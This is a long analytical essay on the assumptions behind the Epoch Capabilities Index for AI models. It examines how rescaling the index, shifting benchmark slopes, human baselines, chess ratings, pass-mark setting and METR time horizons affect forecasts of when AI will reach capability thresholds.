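Data could contradict the assumption of a common shape. If the three models had scored 27%, 50% and 62% on the harder benchmark, the second distance would have been half the first instead of twice the first, and no choice of slope or difficulty could have reconciled the two benchmarks. But about four fifths of the possible scores are missing from Ho and colleagues' data, and the rest are noisy, so a moderate difference in shape could easily be mistaken for noise. Lewis observes that real benchmarks follow an S-curve to varying degrees and sees no reason to expect them all to have the same shape.

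There is reason to share his doubt, because the designers of a maths contest and a programming test have no particular reason to spread the difficulty of their tasks in the same pattern. Suppose each task has a capability threshold, so that every model above it solves the task and every model below it fails. A benchmark's score is then the share of its tasks whose thresholds lie below the model's capability, and the shape of its curve depends only on how the designers spread those thresholds. A common logistic curve would require every benchmark to have the same spread, with most tasks near the middle and fewer towards both ends.

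All-or-nothing tasks also lead to a puzzle that Lewis takes from the psychologist Joel Michell. Such tasks rank models perfectly but give no information about the distances between them, so it seems odd that an interval scale should exist only as long as the tasks are imperfect. Lewis also gives a possible answer, which is that a gradual rise in the success rate carries more information than a sudden jump. This is right only if the gradual rise comes from how ability works rather than from measurement error.

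### What equal slopes would secure

A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML but by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, because the benchmarks have different slopes.

A Rasch model gives every question the same slope, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. If one AI model has three times the odds of another on an easy question, it also has three times the odds on a hard one, so a comparison between the two does not depend on which questions they were given. The unit would have the same kind of fixed meaning as an Elo point. Lewis thinks someone could perhaps assemble a set of AI benchmarks with roughly equal slopes, although it would be hard. A good fit would prove little until it was confirmed on other data, because the builder would have picked the benchmarks for fitting the Rasch model.

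Even if the index were confirmed to be a Rasch scale, it would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and it would still be unclear how those odds relate to broader ability. Lewis also points to chess, where the best engines now never lose to a human. Their odds of winning are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

The Rasch model does not even settle which numbers should be evenly spaced. Define S = e^C and T = e^D. The odds of success are then

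e^(C − D) = S / T

This is the Bradley–Terry form, which uses strengths (S) instead of ratings (C). Models at 0, 1 and 2 on the C scale have strengths of about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the two gaps are equal in C, but in S the second is 2.7 times the first. Both versions predict exactly the same scores. Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies S by a fixed factor, so the choice between them is whether to describe equal progress as adding the same amount each time or multiplying by the same factor.

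### What rescaling does to a date

Suppose the best model scores 10 in year 0, 20 in year 1 and 30 in year 2, and the threshold score is 50. A straight line through these scores reaches the threshold in year 4.

Another forecaster thinks the square root of the score is a better measure of capability. The three scores become 3.16, 4.47 and 5.48, and the threshold becomes 7.07. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1.16 a year and reaches the threshold in year 3.3. A third forecaster squares the scores, which gives 100, 400 and 900, with a threshold of 2,500. The best-fitting line now rises by 400 a year and reaches the threshold in year 6.1. All three forecasters put the scores and the threshold in the same order.

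The forecasters disagree on the date because each assumes that the trend is straight on a different scale. Changing the units alone would not change the date. If the forecaster who squares the scores also converted the original straight line, it would become a curve and reach 2,500 in year 4.

The past scores in this example barely show which scale is right for a straight line, though in principle they could. Converted back to the original scale, the line fitted to the square roots misses the three scores by at most 0.9 points, and the line fitted to the squares misses them by at most 1.8. The frontier of the ECI gains about as many points a year as this invented one. GPT-4's 90% interval on the ECI is more than nine points wide, so errors of one or two points would not stand out.

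The three lines differ far more in the future than in the past. The table shows the year each line reaches a nearer threshold and a more distant one.

| Threshold score | Straight in square roots | Straight in the original scores | Straight in squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 24.8 |

The choice of scale moves the forecast date by about half a year for a threshold just above the latest score, and by almost two decades for a score of 100.

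### Benchmarks that change along with the models

People keep writing new benchmarks as models improve, though the discussion so far has treated the benchmarks as fixed. Designers aim for a difficulty that separates current and near-future models from one another. Economists would call the benchmarks endogenous, meaning that they depend partly on what they measure.

Lewis explains the danger with a deliberately bad index, the rank of a model among all models released so far. A developer with a much better model could release it alone and raise the top rank by one, or first release a hundred small improvements leading up to it and raise the top rank by about a hundred. The speed of progress on this index would depend on the release schedule.

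The ECI does not have this fault, but errors in its benchmark slopes can cause a similar one. Suppose a new model raises the best score on a benchmark from 27% to 73%. This is a gain of 2 units if the benchmark's slope is 1, but only 1 unit if the slope is 2. If new benchmarks are steeper than old ones and the fit underestimates the difference, steady progress will look faster than it is, and slowing progress may look steady. If new benchmarks are shallower, the error goes the other way. Estimating the slopes correctly depends on having models tested on both old and new benchmarks, and on the assumption of a common curve.

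Lewis reran Epoch AI's published code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Without the penalty on large values that Ho and colleagues use, the ratio was about 2. The newer benchmarks also focus more on maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, where recent models are strongest, so the kind of capability the index measures may have shifted too. Lewis suspects this explains some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

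The steeper slopes make a distorted trend possible but do not establish it, and Lewis acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Steeper slopes would also appear if the benchmarks really had become sharper and the fit had allowed for this correctly. Or the slopes of the older benchmarks may be poor estimates, because most of the tested models are recent and score close to the ceiling on them. Lewis also chose the 2024 cut-off himself and had to look up some missing release dates.

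In the first of two relevant checks, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index, repeating this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 raw units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. At rates in that range, reaching a threshold as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4 would take between 1.6 and 2.4 years. So the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But each random selection still mostly pairs old models with old tests and new models with new ones, so the check can't detect a distortion that affects the whole collection.

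In the other check, Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publications with benchmarks the companies do not report, using only tests from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is between two and three months of progress at the average rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate training for the tests, but the comparison does not cover how designers choose the difficulty of new benchmarks.

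### The same dispute in educational testing

Psychometricians faced these problems decades ago. In *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975), Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes. He looked for an order-preserving change of the ability scale that would remove this pattern. Stretching the upper part of the scale flattens the steeper slopes of the harder questions, because the same rise in the success rate then takes more units. The curves are no longer all logistic, but the predictions stay the same.

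Lewis sees the same pattern in the ECI's benchmarks, where slopes increase with difficulty. Stretching the upper part of the ECI could make hard benchmarks no steeper than easy ones, and the frontier would then appear to rise faster in recent years than it does on the published index. The benchmark curves would no longer share the same shape, as they do on the published scale, where only their slopes vary with difficulty. Benchmark results probably can't show that either scale has the true gaps.

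The closest equivalent to the ECI in school testing is vertical scaling, which places tests for different school years on one scale. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully sit the same test, so designers connect the tests step by step through neighbouring years, much as the ECI connects old and new models through shared benchmarks. Lewis calls vertical scaling notoriously difficult. Depending on the method, the scale contracts or expands towards the top, so pupils' progress seems to slow down or speed up, and there is little evidence for choosing one method over another. The ECI also has less data to work with, a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models, while a school question bank may hold hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of pupils.

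*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, shows how much can depend on the scale. Bond and Lang used two large American surveys that followed children's reading scores from kindergarten to third grade. On the usual scales, the gap between black and white children grew over these years. They then rescaled the scores without changing their order. Plausible rescalings turned the growth of the gap into a decline in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. They concluded that all of the growth up to first grade, and some of the later growth, probably reflected choices about the scale.

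If one pupil improves from 10 to 30 points and another from 8 to 26, the gap between them grows from 2 points to 4. In base-10 logarithms, the same gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. Both pupils improve and the first stays ahead on either scale. Only the comparison between the gaps changes. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down also compare gaps. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* criticises the habit of looking for speed-ups and turning points in plots of benchmark scores.

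### How far the objection reaches

Lewis considers the choice between different S-curves a relatively minor issue. It would affect small gaps, such as the one between two versions of the same model, but not the overall pattern. To show this, he replaces each model's ECI with its rank, which removes all information about the size of the gaps. Rank and ECI correlate at about 0.97, and the charts look much the same.

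This is good evidence that the index describes the past reasonably well, but weaker evidence about the future. Two scales can look almost identical over the range where models have scores and diverge beyond it. In the worked example above, the original scores and their squares correlate at 0.99, but the crossing dates for a score of 50 are two years apart.

In the comments on the essay, a reader asked how the link function could be a minor issue if the worry about changing benchmarks depends entirely on it. Lewis answered that these are two different assumptions. Replacing one S-curve with another for all benchmarks should do little harm, he said, but letting each benchmark have its own shape removes the basis for a common scale. The reader also asked what evidence could settle the matter, and suggested refitting the index with other curves, or only with benchmarks older than the models they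 score. Lewis expected the trends to mostly survive these checks. He would not take this as proof that the index is sound, but he would count a trend that disappeared as strong evidence against it.

His caution is consistent, since a distortion common to all versions of the index would also survive the checks. His caution also means that a forecaster cannot tell from the objection in which direction to correct a date, or by how much.

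Lewis accepts that the gaps are not entirely arbitrary. He thinks capability is closer to a straight-line function of the ECI than to, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250. People can also rank some gaps without a proper scale. In his example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. The index therefore carries more information than an ordinal scale but less than an interval scale. This rules out the most extreme rescalings and the extreme dates they would produce, but it still allows mild rescalings.

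Another defence is that a scale only has to predict well. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so early thermometers differed slightly on which steps in temperature were equal, but people could use them long before physicists had a theory that settled the question. Ho and colleagues similarly note that many uses of their scores do not depend on what a score means in itself. Forecasting a crossing date is one of these uses. The forecast can work even if 10 points are not the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, as long as the frontier keeps rising on this scale in the way the forecast assumes and the threshold is in the right place.

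This defence works for forecasting dates, but not for claiming that equal gaps are equally impressive. It also leaves no reason to expect the straight line to continue except that it has held so far. Steady research effort might be a reason to expect steady gains if equal gaps were equal amounts of capability. But if the gaps depend partly on the curve and the benchmarks, a change in the benchmarks could bend the line even if the pace of research stayed the same.

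### Short and long extrapolations

How much a rescaling can move a date depends above all on the distance to the threshold. Let S be the current score, r the current yearly gain and Δ the distance to the threshold. If progress is actually steady on another scale f(x), and not on the index, the wait is

[f(S + Δ) − f(S)] / (f′(S) × r) ≈ Δ/r + (f″(S) / 2f′(S)) × Δ²/r

Here f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of f. The first term on the right is the straight-line wait. The second is the error from using the wrong scale. It grows with the square of the distance to the threshold, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

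We can start from GPT-5's ECI score of 150 and a gain of 13.1 points a year, and assume that each further point adds 1% more capability than the one before. This distortion is mild, because the 25th point adds about 1.3 times as much as the first. If capability grows at a constant pace, the dates shift as follows.

| Threshold score | Straight-line wait | Extra wait from the distortion |
|---|---|---|
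| 155 | 5 months | 3 days |
| 175 | 23 months | 3 months |
| 200 | 46 months | 13 months |

If each point stood for 1% less capability than the one before, the forecast dates would move earlier instead of later. For a threshold a few months away, unequal gaps hardly matter, and ordinary noise in the scores is a bigger concern. For a date two years away, a mild distortion shifts the forecast by a few months. Beyond that, the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that equal gaps take equal time.

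Rescaling the index can create or remove bends in its trend, so a forecast from an accelerating curve depends more on the choice of scale than a forecast from a straight line. Thresholds above any existing model's score carry an additional risk. The index's upper range depends on new benchmarks on which most models still score very low, where the S-curve is nearly flat and its exact shape matters most. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks for this reason. Even higher on the index, a model's score will depend on benchmarks that nobody has written yet.

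Lewis complains that forecasters who extend a trend to a threshold can put off asking what the numbers mean, because the link between the numbers and anything people care about then depends entirely on the choice of threshold. He does not object to the extrapolation itself.

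## Can human scores and benchmark scores mark a threshold on the index?

The formula for the crossing date needs a threshold score. Nothing in the ECI indicates whether a model able to do an accountant's job would score 160 or 220, so the forecaster has to choose the number and defend it. If the frontier gains 13.1 points a year, as in the earlier examples, each point of error in the threshold moves the date by four weeks.

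The index equation alone can place some thresholds. It can convert a target benchmark score into an index score, and it can place people on the index if they took the same tests as the models.

### A target score on a benchmark

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the best model will score 80% on a particular benchmark. Rearranged, the earlier formula for the distance between a model and a benchmark gives the threshold:

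C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the target as a fraction. For 80%, the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.386. For WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the two benchmarks of equal difficulty in Epoch AI's example, the threshold is 145.4 + 1.386/0.08 = 162.7 on WeirdML and 145.4 + 1.386/0.21 = 152.0 on ARC-AGI.

| Target score | Threshold on WeirdML | Threshold on ARC-AGI | Time between them at 13.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
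| 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 | none |
| 80% | 162.7 | 152.0 | 10 months |
| 95% | 182.2 | 159.4 | 21 months |

A benchmark's difficulty marks only the 50% point. The threshold for any other target score also depends on the slope, and the slope matters more as the target approaches 100%. A published slope of 0.08 could have been rounded from anything between 0.075 and 0.085, a range that shifts the 80% threshold on WeirdML by about two index points and the 95% threshold by almost five.

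The target score also has to be rescaled the way Epoch AI rescales the scores in the index, to correct for guessing and faulty questions. On a test with four options per question, the correction for guessing turns a raw score of 80% into 73%. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.08, a forecaster who uses the raw score sets the threshold almost five index points too high. The lower tiers of the first FrontierMath had so many faulty problems that no model could reach a raw score of 80%.

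A threshold found this way is the capability at which a typical model would reach the target, but individual models can differ widely. Epoch AI publishes 90% bands for the expected score on several benchmarks and warns that a model's score may fall outside them. In an early edition of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had an ECI of 136.2 and scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest in school mathematics. A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason had almost the same ECI, 136.4, but scored 51%.

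This makes the forecast date somewhat late if the question is when any model will reach the target, because one model that is unusually good at the benchmark is enough. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Ho and colleagues suggest that for a single benchmark it may be better to extrapolate its own scores. That works best once models have begun to score well on it but are not yet close to the maximum score.

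A target score near a benchmark's ceiling also gives a less precise threshold. In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Håvard Tveit Ihle and Mathias Bynke give an example from FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In their simplified model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

Both margins come from the same scatter of about four percentage points in the score. The S-curve is about five times as steep at 50% as at 95%, so that scatter covers about five times as many index points at 95%. At 13.1 index points a year, the margin is about three weeks at 50% and almost four months at 95%. Ihle and Bynke warn that scores scatter less near the ends of the curve than they assumed, so the margin at 95% is probably too wide.

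### Benchmarks that no model can do yet

Forecasters are usually most interested in benchmarks that are still far too hard for any model, but the positions of these benchmarks on the index are the least certain. If every model scores near zero, the results show that the benchmark is well above the models but give little indication of how far above.

In an invented example, a model with an ECI of 140 answers one of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, and a model at 150 answers two. These scores fit a slope of 0.07 and a difficulty, or 50% threshold, of 205. If the better model had answered three correctly, the slope would be 0.11 and the difficulty 181. One extra correct answer, which could easily be luck, lowers the threshold by 24 points and brings the forecast date forward by almost two years.

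Low scores come from the flat lower end of the S-curve, where a shallow curve with a distant midpoint looks almost the same as a steep curve with a nearby one. The two become distinguishable only when some model starts to score well. In practice, the fit combines many models and its assumptions restrict the slopes, so real estimates are less erratic than this one. Ho and colleagues still report much wider error margins for the hardest benchmarks.

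They also suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make the forecast dates too late. The error should shrink as models improve, so a forecaster should recompute the threshold as well as the trend whenever new results arrive.

Even a well-placed benchmark threshold only lets us forecast when AI will reach a certain test score. To forecast when AI will match a skilled professional, we need a threshold based on human performance.

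### Human groups on the same scale

The index equation can be applied to people as well as models. If people have taken some of the benchmarks, their scores can go into the table as if they came from another model, and the fit will give them a capability score. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published in March 2026, does this with human scores collected from earlier studies.

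The lab sorted the scores into groups. Average Humans are crowd workers and other people without special training. Skilled Generalists have an advanced education in a different field from the test. Domain Experts are specialists at PhD level. Top Performers are elite individuals or the best result on record. The lab also created committees, which are scored by a group's majority vote or team result.

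| Group | Human scores behind it | Capability | Forecast or estimated crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | 2.97 | no date given |
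| Top Performer | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% | 4.53 | October 2027 |

(MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, ScienceQA school science, GSM8K and MATH mathematics at two levels, OSWorld the use of a computer, PRBench Finance professional finance tasks, and GeoBench the location of photographs. The lab also lists an Average Human score on TriviaQA, a quiz, although it removed that benchmark from the main analysis.)

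The capability scores use a version of the raw scale with a different zero, so they can't be compared with the raw scores quoted earlier. The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including WinoGrande, which had set the zero, and used ScienceQA as the new anchor. On this scale, GPT-5 has the highest score of any model in the lab's data, at 2.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54, level with the Domain Experts, and the Skilled Generalists score just below Claude 3 Opus.

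The lab estimated the dates by drawing a straight line through the scores of the top three models at each point in time. The line reaches the Top Performers' score in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This date also depends on an assumed rate of progress.

### How firm is the Top Performer threshold?

The lab acknowledges that its ten-month interval leaves out uncertainty about the threshold itself. The published dates imply that the lab's trend line rises by about 0.82 units a year. At that rate, an error of 0.34 units in the threshold of 4.53 would move the date by five months, which is the distance from October 2027 to either end of the interval. An error of one unit would move it by more than a year.

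Errors of this size are plausible because the threshold is based on two scores, one from the top player on GeoBench and the other from a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their skills are unrelated, and neither took the other's benchmark. The lab entered the student's result under the hardest level of MATH, although the source for that result gives a score for all levels combined.

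The other groups have little data too. Two sets of experts differ by more than 11 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. A difference of that size would correspond to about three ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about eight on one as shallow as WeirdML. The Skilled Generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it shows only that the questions were too hard for them. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The figure for PRBench Finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another, not a test score.

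Testing conditions also differ. The 35% on FrontierMath counts every problem solved by at least one of several teams. The teams had about 40 participants in total and worked for up to four and a half hours with internet access. Presumably, a mathematician working alone for an afternoon would score lower and a team with a month would score higher. The lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI.

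### Why average humans came out above experts

When the lab put all the benchmarks back in, Average Humans scored higher than both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts. This resulted from who took which test and how the index determines difficulty.

The eight benchmarks that the lab had removed are mostly tests of common sense or visual reasoning. Some of them, such as ARC-AGI, were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, which involves predicting what will happen in simple physical scenes, and crowd workers scored 77% on ARC-AGI. A benchmark's difficulty on the index is estimated almost entirely from AI results, so if models do badly on VPCT, it is rated as difficult and people get a lot of credit for doing well on it.

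Suppose every slope is 1, and AI results put a puzzle benchmark at a difficulty of 3 and a chemistry exam at 2. An average person who has taken only the puzzles scores 88%, which places them two units above the puzzles' difficulty, at 5. A chemist who has taken only the exam also scores 88% and is placed at 4. The average person would probably fail the exam, and the chemist would probably do very well on the puzzles, but neither result is in the data.

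The lab tried filling in such gaps by assigning 100% to the Skilled Generalists and experts wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then ranked above the Average Humans again, whose score was still too high. The lab attributes the remaining error to missing scores for average people on hard benchmarks.

More human data could probably correct the order of the human groups, but it would not solve the problem of placing people and AI on one scale. If people score higher on the puzzles than on the exam and AI models do the reverse, then, with equal slopes, no pair of difficulties can fit both, and any compromise will misplace people, AI models or both. School examiners face a similar problem when a question is harder for one group of pupils than for another group of the same ability, and they often drop it.

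The lab's filter follows the same logic by keeping only the technical and scientific tests, on which the order of difficulty is roughly the same for people and models. This is reasonable, but it means that a score of 2.54 marks the level of a Domain Expert only on technical and scientific benchmarks. The sensible order of the groups is also not strong evidence for the method, because the lab had left out the benchmarks that disrupted that order.

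### One threshold or several?

The lab later replaced its single scale with one for each of four abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), written at the end of August, scores every model and human group on all four. Each benchmark depends on the abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicts held-out scores much better than a single-number index. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

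- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have probably passed every human group, including the Top Performers.
- On fluid intelligence, which consists mainly of abstract puzzles, the best models are at about the level of Skilled Generalists. The trend reaches Domain Experts in spring 2027 and Top Performers in mid-2028.
- On agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks that a model works through by itself, models were just reaching Skilled Generalists. The trend reaches the Committee of Domain Experts in mid-2027.
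- On older question-answering tests, the lab makes no forecast, because nobody has run them on recent models.

The single date of October 2027 becomes a range from "already passed" to mid-2028, depending on the ability. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach "expert level" therefore has to specify which ability they mean.

Experts with a PhD in the field scored 43% on a set of chemistry questions about hazardous knowledge, while the best model scored 81%. The lab notes that every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups on the ability these questions test, and it concludes that scores on such tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do science.

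The human thresholds are also less certain than the dates suggest. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the calculation did not produce a single answer without further assumptions. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees to be at least as good as their members. This means the order of the human groups, which came out wrong in the earlier study, is now largely assumed.

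Even then, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but placed the human groups differently. In those four, models are still below the average human on fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human group on agentic capabilities. Some forecast dates shift by a few months and others by years.

The lab also relabelled some of the same people and scores. It now counts the Olympiad medallist as a Domain Expert instead of a Top Performer, and assigns the 89.8% on MMLU to top high-school students instead of Domain Experts. The original Top Performer threshold rested on two results, and only the GeoBench player's is still in that group.

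### The objection from employment

The lab also posted its first study on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that the claims clearly could not be true, because average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The commenter thought that the study showed AI handling increasingly complex tasks, and that the group names obscured this.

Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that passing a group does not mean that AI can replace its members, a caveat also included in the study. Real work involves ambiguity, social context, judgement under uncertainty and long stretches of revision, all of which benchmarks deliberately remove. But she defended the narrower claim that leading models got better results than real experts who sat these tests under time limits.

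Both sides are right about different thresholds. A model that beats the experts' test scores has passed a real marker. But the experts still have jobs, so either that marker is well below the capability needed to do their work, or something other than capability, such as cost or trust, keeps them employed. Either way, forecasters can't use the Domain Expert score as the threshold for effects on jobs. Names like "Domain Expert" encourage that mistake, and "GPQA experts' level" would have been safer.

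### Chess, where people and programs had the same ratings

Computer chess avoided most of these problems. People and programs played the same game, often against each other, so their ratings came from the same kind of evidence. Nobody had to decide which benchmarks to include, and the world champion's rating was an obvious threshold.

Early forecasts did not use ratings. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong by almost three decades. By the 1980s, programs had played rated opponents long enough to show a trend. The American program Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983, which is master level, and Deep Thought reached about 2,550 roughly five years later. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,800 in 1990.

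A straight line through the two programs' ratings rises by 60 points a year and reaches Kasparov's 2,800 around the start of 1993. But the programs' ratings came from the American federation, and Kasparov's came from the international one. Elo ratings have no true zero, so ratings from two lists are comparable only to the extent that the lists share players. If the American list rated players of the same strength 100 points higher, Kasparov's equivalent rating would be 2,900, and the line would reach it in late 1994.

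The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the progress of chess programs. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, almost three years before Kurzweil's deadline. The straight line through Belle and Deep Thought would have given a date between two and four years too early. With a well-placed threshold, the remaining error was far smaller than Simon and Newell's and came mainly from the rate of progress.

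The chess threshold worked because people cared about what the rating measured, winning at chess. Lewis points out that such ratings do not generalize beyond beating opponents. Deep Blue's victory did not indicate when a computer would be able to teach chess or write a book about it.

### How examiners set pass marks

Most capabilities have no world champion whose rating could mark the threshold, so somebody has to judge where it lies. Examiners do this routinely, because a scale of ability does not determine who should qualify as a nurse or pass a school year. They call this standard setting. One widely used version is the bookmark method, which American test developers introduced in the 1990s for tests built on item response theory.

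The organisers first print the questions in a booklet, ordered from easiest to hardest by how test-takers did on them. A panel of teachers or practitioners then agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, the one who only just deserves to pass. Each panellist places a bookmark where this candidate's chance of a correct answer falls below a fixed level, often two thirds. The panellists discuss their bookmarks, often with figures on how many candidates would pass, and may move them in further rounds. The median bookmark usually determines the pass mark.

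The last step uses the same inversion as a benchmark target. For a success rate of two thirds, p/(1 − p) is 2, so the threshold is

C = D + ln 2 / α

where D and α now belong to the question at the bookmark. If the question had WeirdML's difficulty and slope, the threshold would be 154.1, and with ARC-AGI's slope it would be 148.7.

The two-thirds success rate is a convention, and a different rate can change the order of the tasks in the booklet. At a 50% chance of success, a task with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08 is easier than one with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.21. At two thirds, the first task is harder, with a threshold of 154.1 compared with 153.3 for the second. The panel therefore has to fix the success rate before anybody sees the booklet.

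For an AI forecast, the panel might consist of engineering managers who decide which tasks a system must handle before they would give it a junior engineer's work. Suppose their bookmarks range from 160 to 175 on the ECI, with a median of 168. At 13.1 points a year, the 15 points between the most lenient and the strictest manager take about 14 months to cover. The forecaster can publish that spread along with the date, and readers who disagree with the panel can look up the tasks and choose their own threshold. The pass mark is still a judgement, but readers can inspect how it was made, which they could not do if the forecaster simply announced that 168 means human level.

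The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds around the world. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, its AI Capability Indicators draw on its decades of experience comparing students and on the expertise of AI researchers to assess whether AI can reproduce abilities that matter for people at school and at work.

Using the bookmark method with the ECI would require more detailed data than the index now has. A panel needs to read individual tasks, each with its own position on the scale, but the index places only whole benchmarks. The method could work in principle, since tasks can be rated on the same kind of scale as those who attempt them, as chess puzzles and players are. Ho and colleagues make the same comparison with chess. The method would be hardest to apply to capabilities that AI does not have yet. No model could solve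 the tasks beyond the bookmark, so AI results could not rank them by difficulty, and AI might not learn to do them in the order that people's difficulty with them suggests.

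## Can time horizons, coding speed-up or revenue mark the threshold?

A forecaster can also set the threshold using a quantity outside the index, such as the length of the tasks a model can do. Unlike an index score, a length of time has a true zero, and most people know what a month's work is. If models with higher index scores can reliably do longer tasks, the forecaster can use the score that corresponds to a month's work as the threshold.

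Economists do something similar with children's test scores, which have no natural unit either. *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) anchored such scores in adult outcomes. If the outcome is earnings, a gain in score is measured by the extra earnings associated with it. Researchers can observe what children earn as adults, but nobody has yet observed the outcome for AI models more capable than today's.

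Converting an index score in this way therefore assumes that the relation fitted to existing models will hold for better ones, and that we know which value of the outside quantity counts as the capability level in question. Neither assumption is more likely to be true because the outside quantity has a true zero.

### From an index score to a task length

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR measures horizons with 228 software tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically times about four attempts at each task by software engineers and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This produced no usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR uses an expert's figure for those. METR then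 runs each AI model on the tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and reads off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

Ho and colleagues connected these horizons to their capability scores. They randomly chose about 60% of the models in METR's data, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% to check the result. The fit was

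time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the raw scale. R² was 0.85, which is better than most single benchmarks managed. GPQA Diamond alone reached 0.75, and the median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

Ho and colleagues do not state the unit of the horizon, but it has to be minutes. GPT-5's raw score of 2.65 gives a horizon of 181, which is about three hours if the unit is minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. If the unit were seconds, GPT-5's horizon would be shorter than GPT-4's.

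The formula fits the older models well, but a model released after the fit less well. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an ECI about 5.6 points above GPT-5's. The formula uses the raw scale, so the table shows the result of applying it to Opus 4.6's ECI converted back to that scale.

| Model | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
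| GPT-5 | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |

Ho and colleagues also used the formula to convert their forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They do not say how many hours they count as a week. In their main text, the forecast is a capability score of 4.4, which gives about 1,920 hours. That is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 working hours. In their appendix it is 4.5, which gives about 2,780 hours, or 16.6 weeks of 168 hours. So the 17 weeks almost certainly come from a score of 4.5 and include nights and weekends.

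The figure of "17 weeks" is easy to misread because a time horizon measures working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, counts a month of work as 167 hours, so 2,780 hours are nearly 17 months of work. Someone who read "17 weeks" as four months on the job would underestimate the forecast horizon by a factor of four, or two doublings. On the index, two doublings are about nine points, or roughly eight months of frontier progress at the 13.1 points a year used in earlier examples.

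### How stable is the conversion?

The number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon is a useful summary of any such conversion. In the formula, a doubling takes ln 2/3.69 = 0.188 raw units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's guidance when it launched the index was 5 points.

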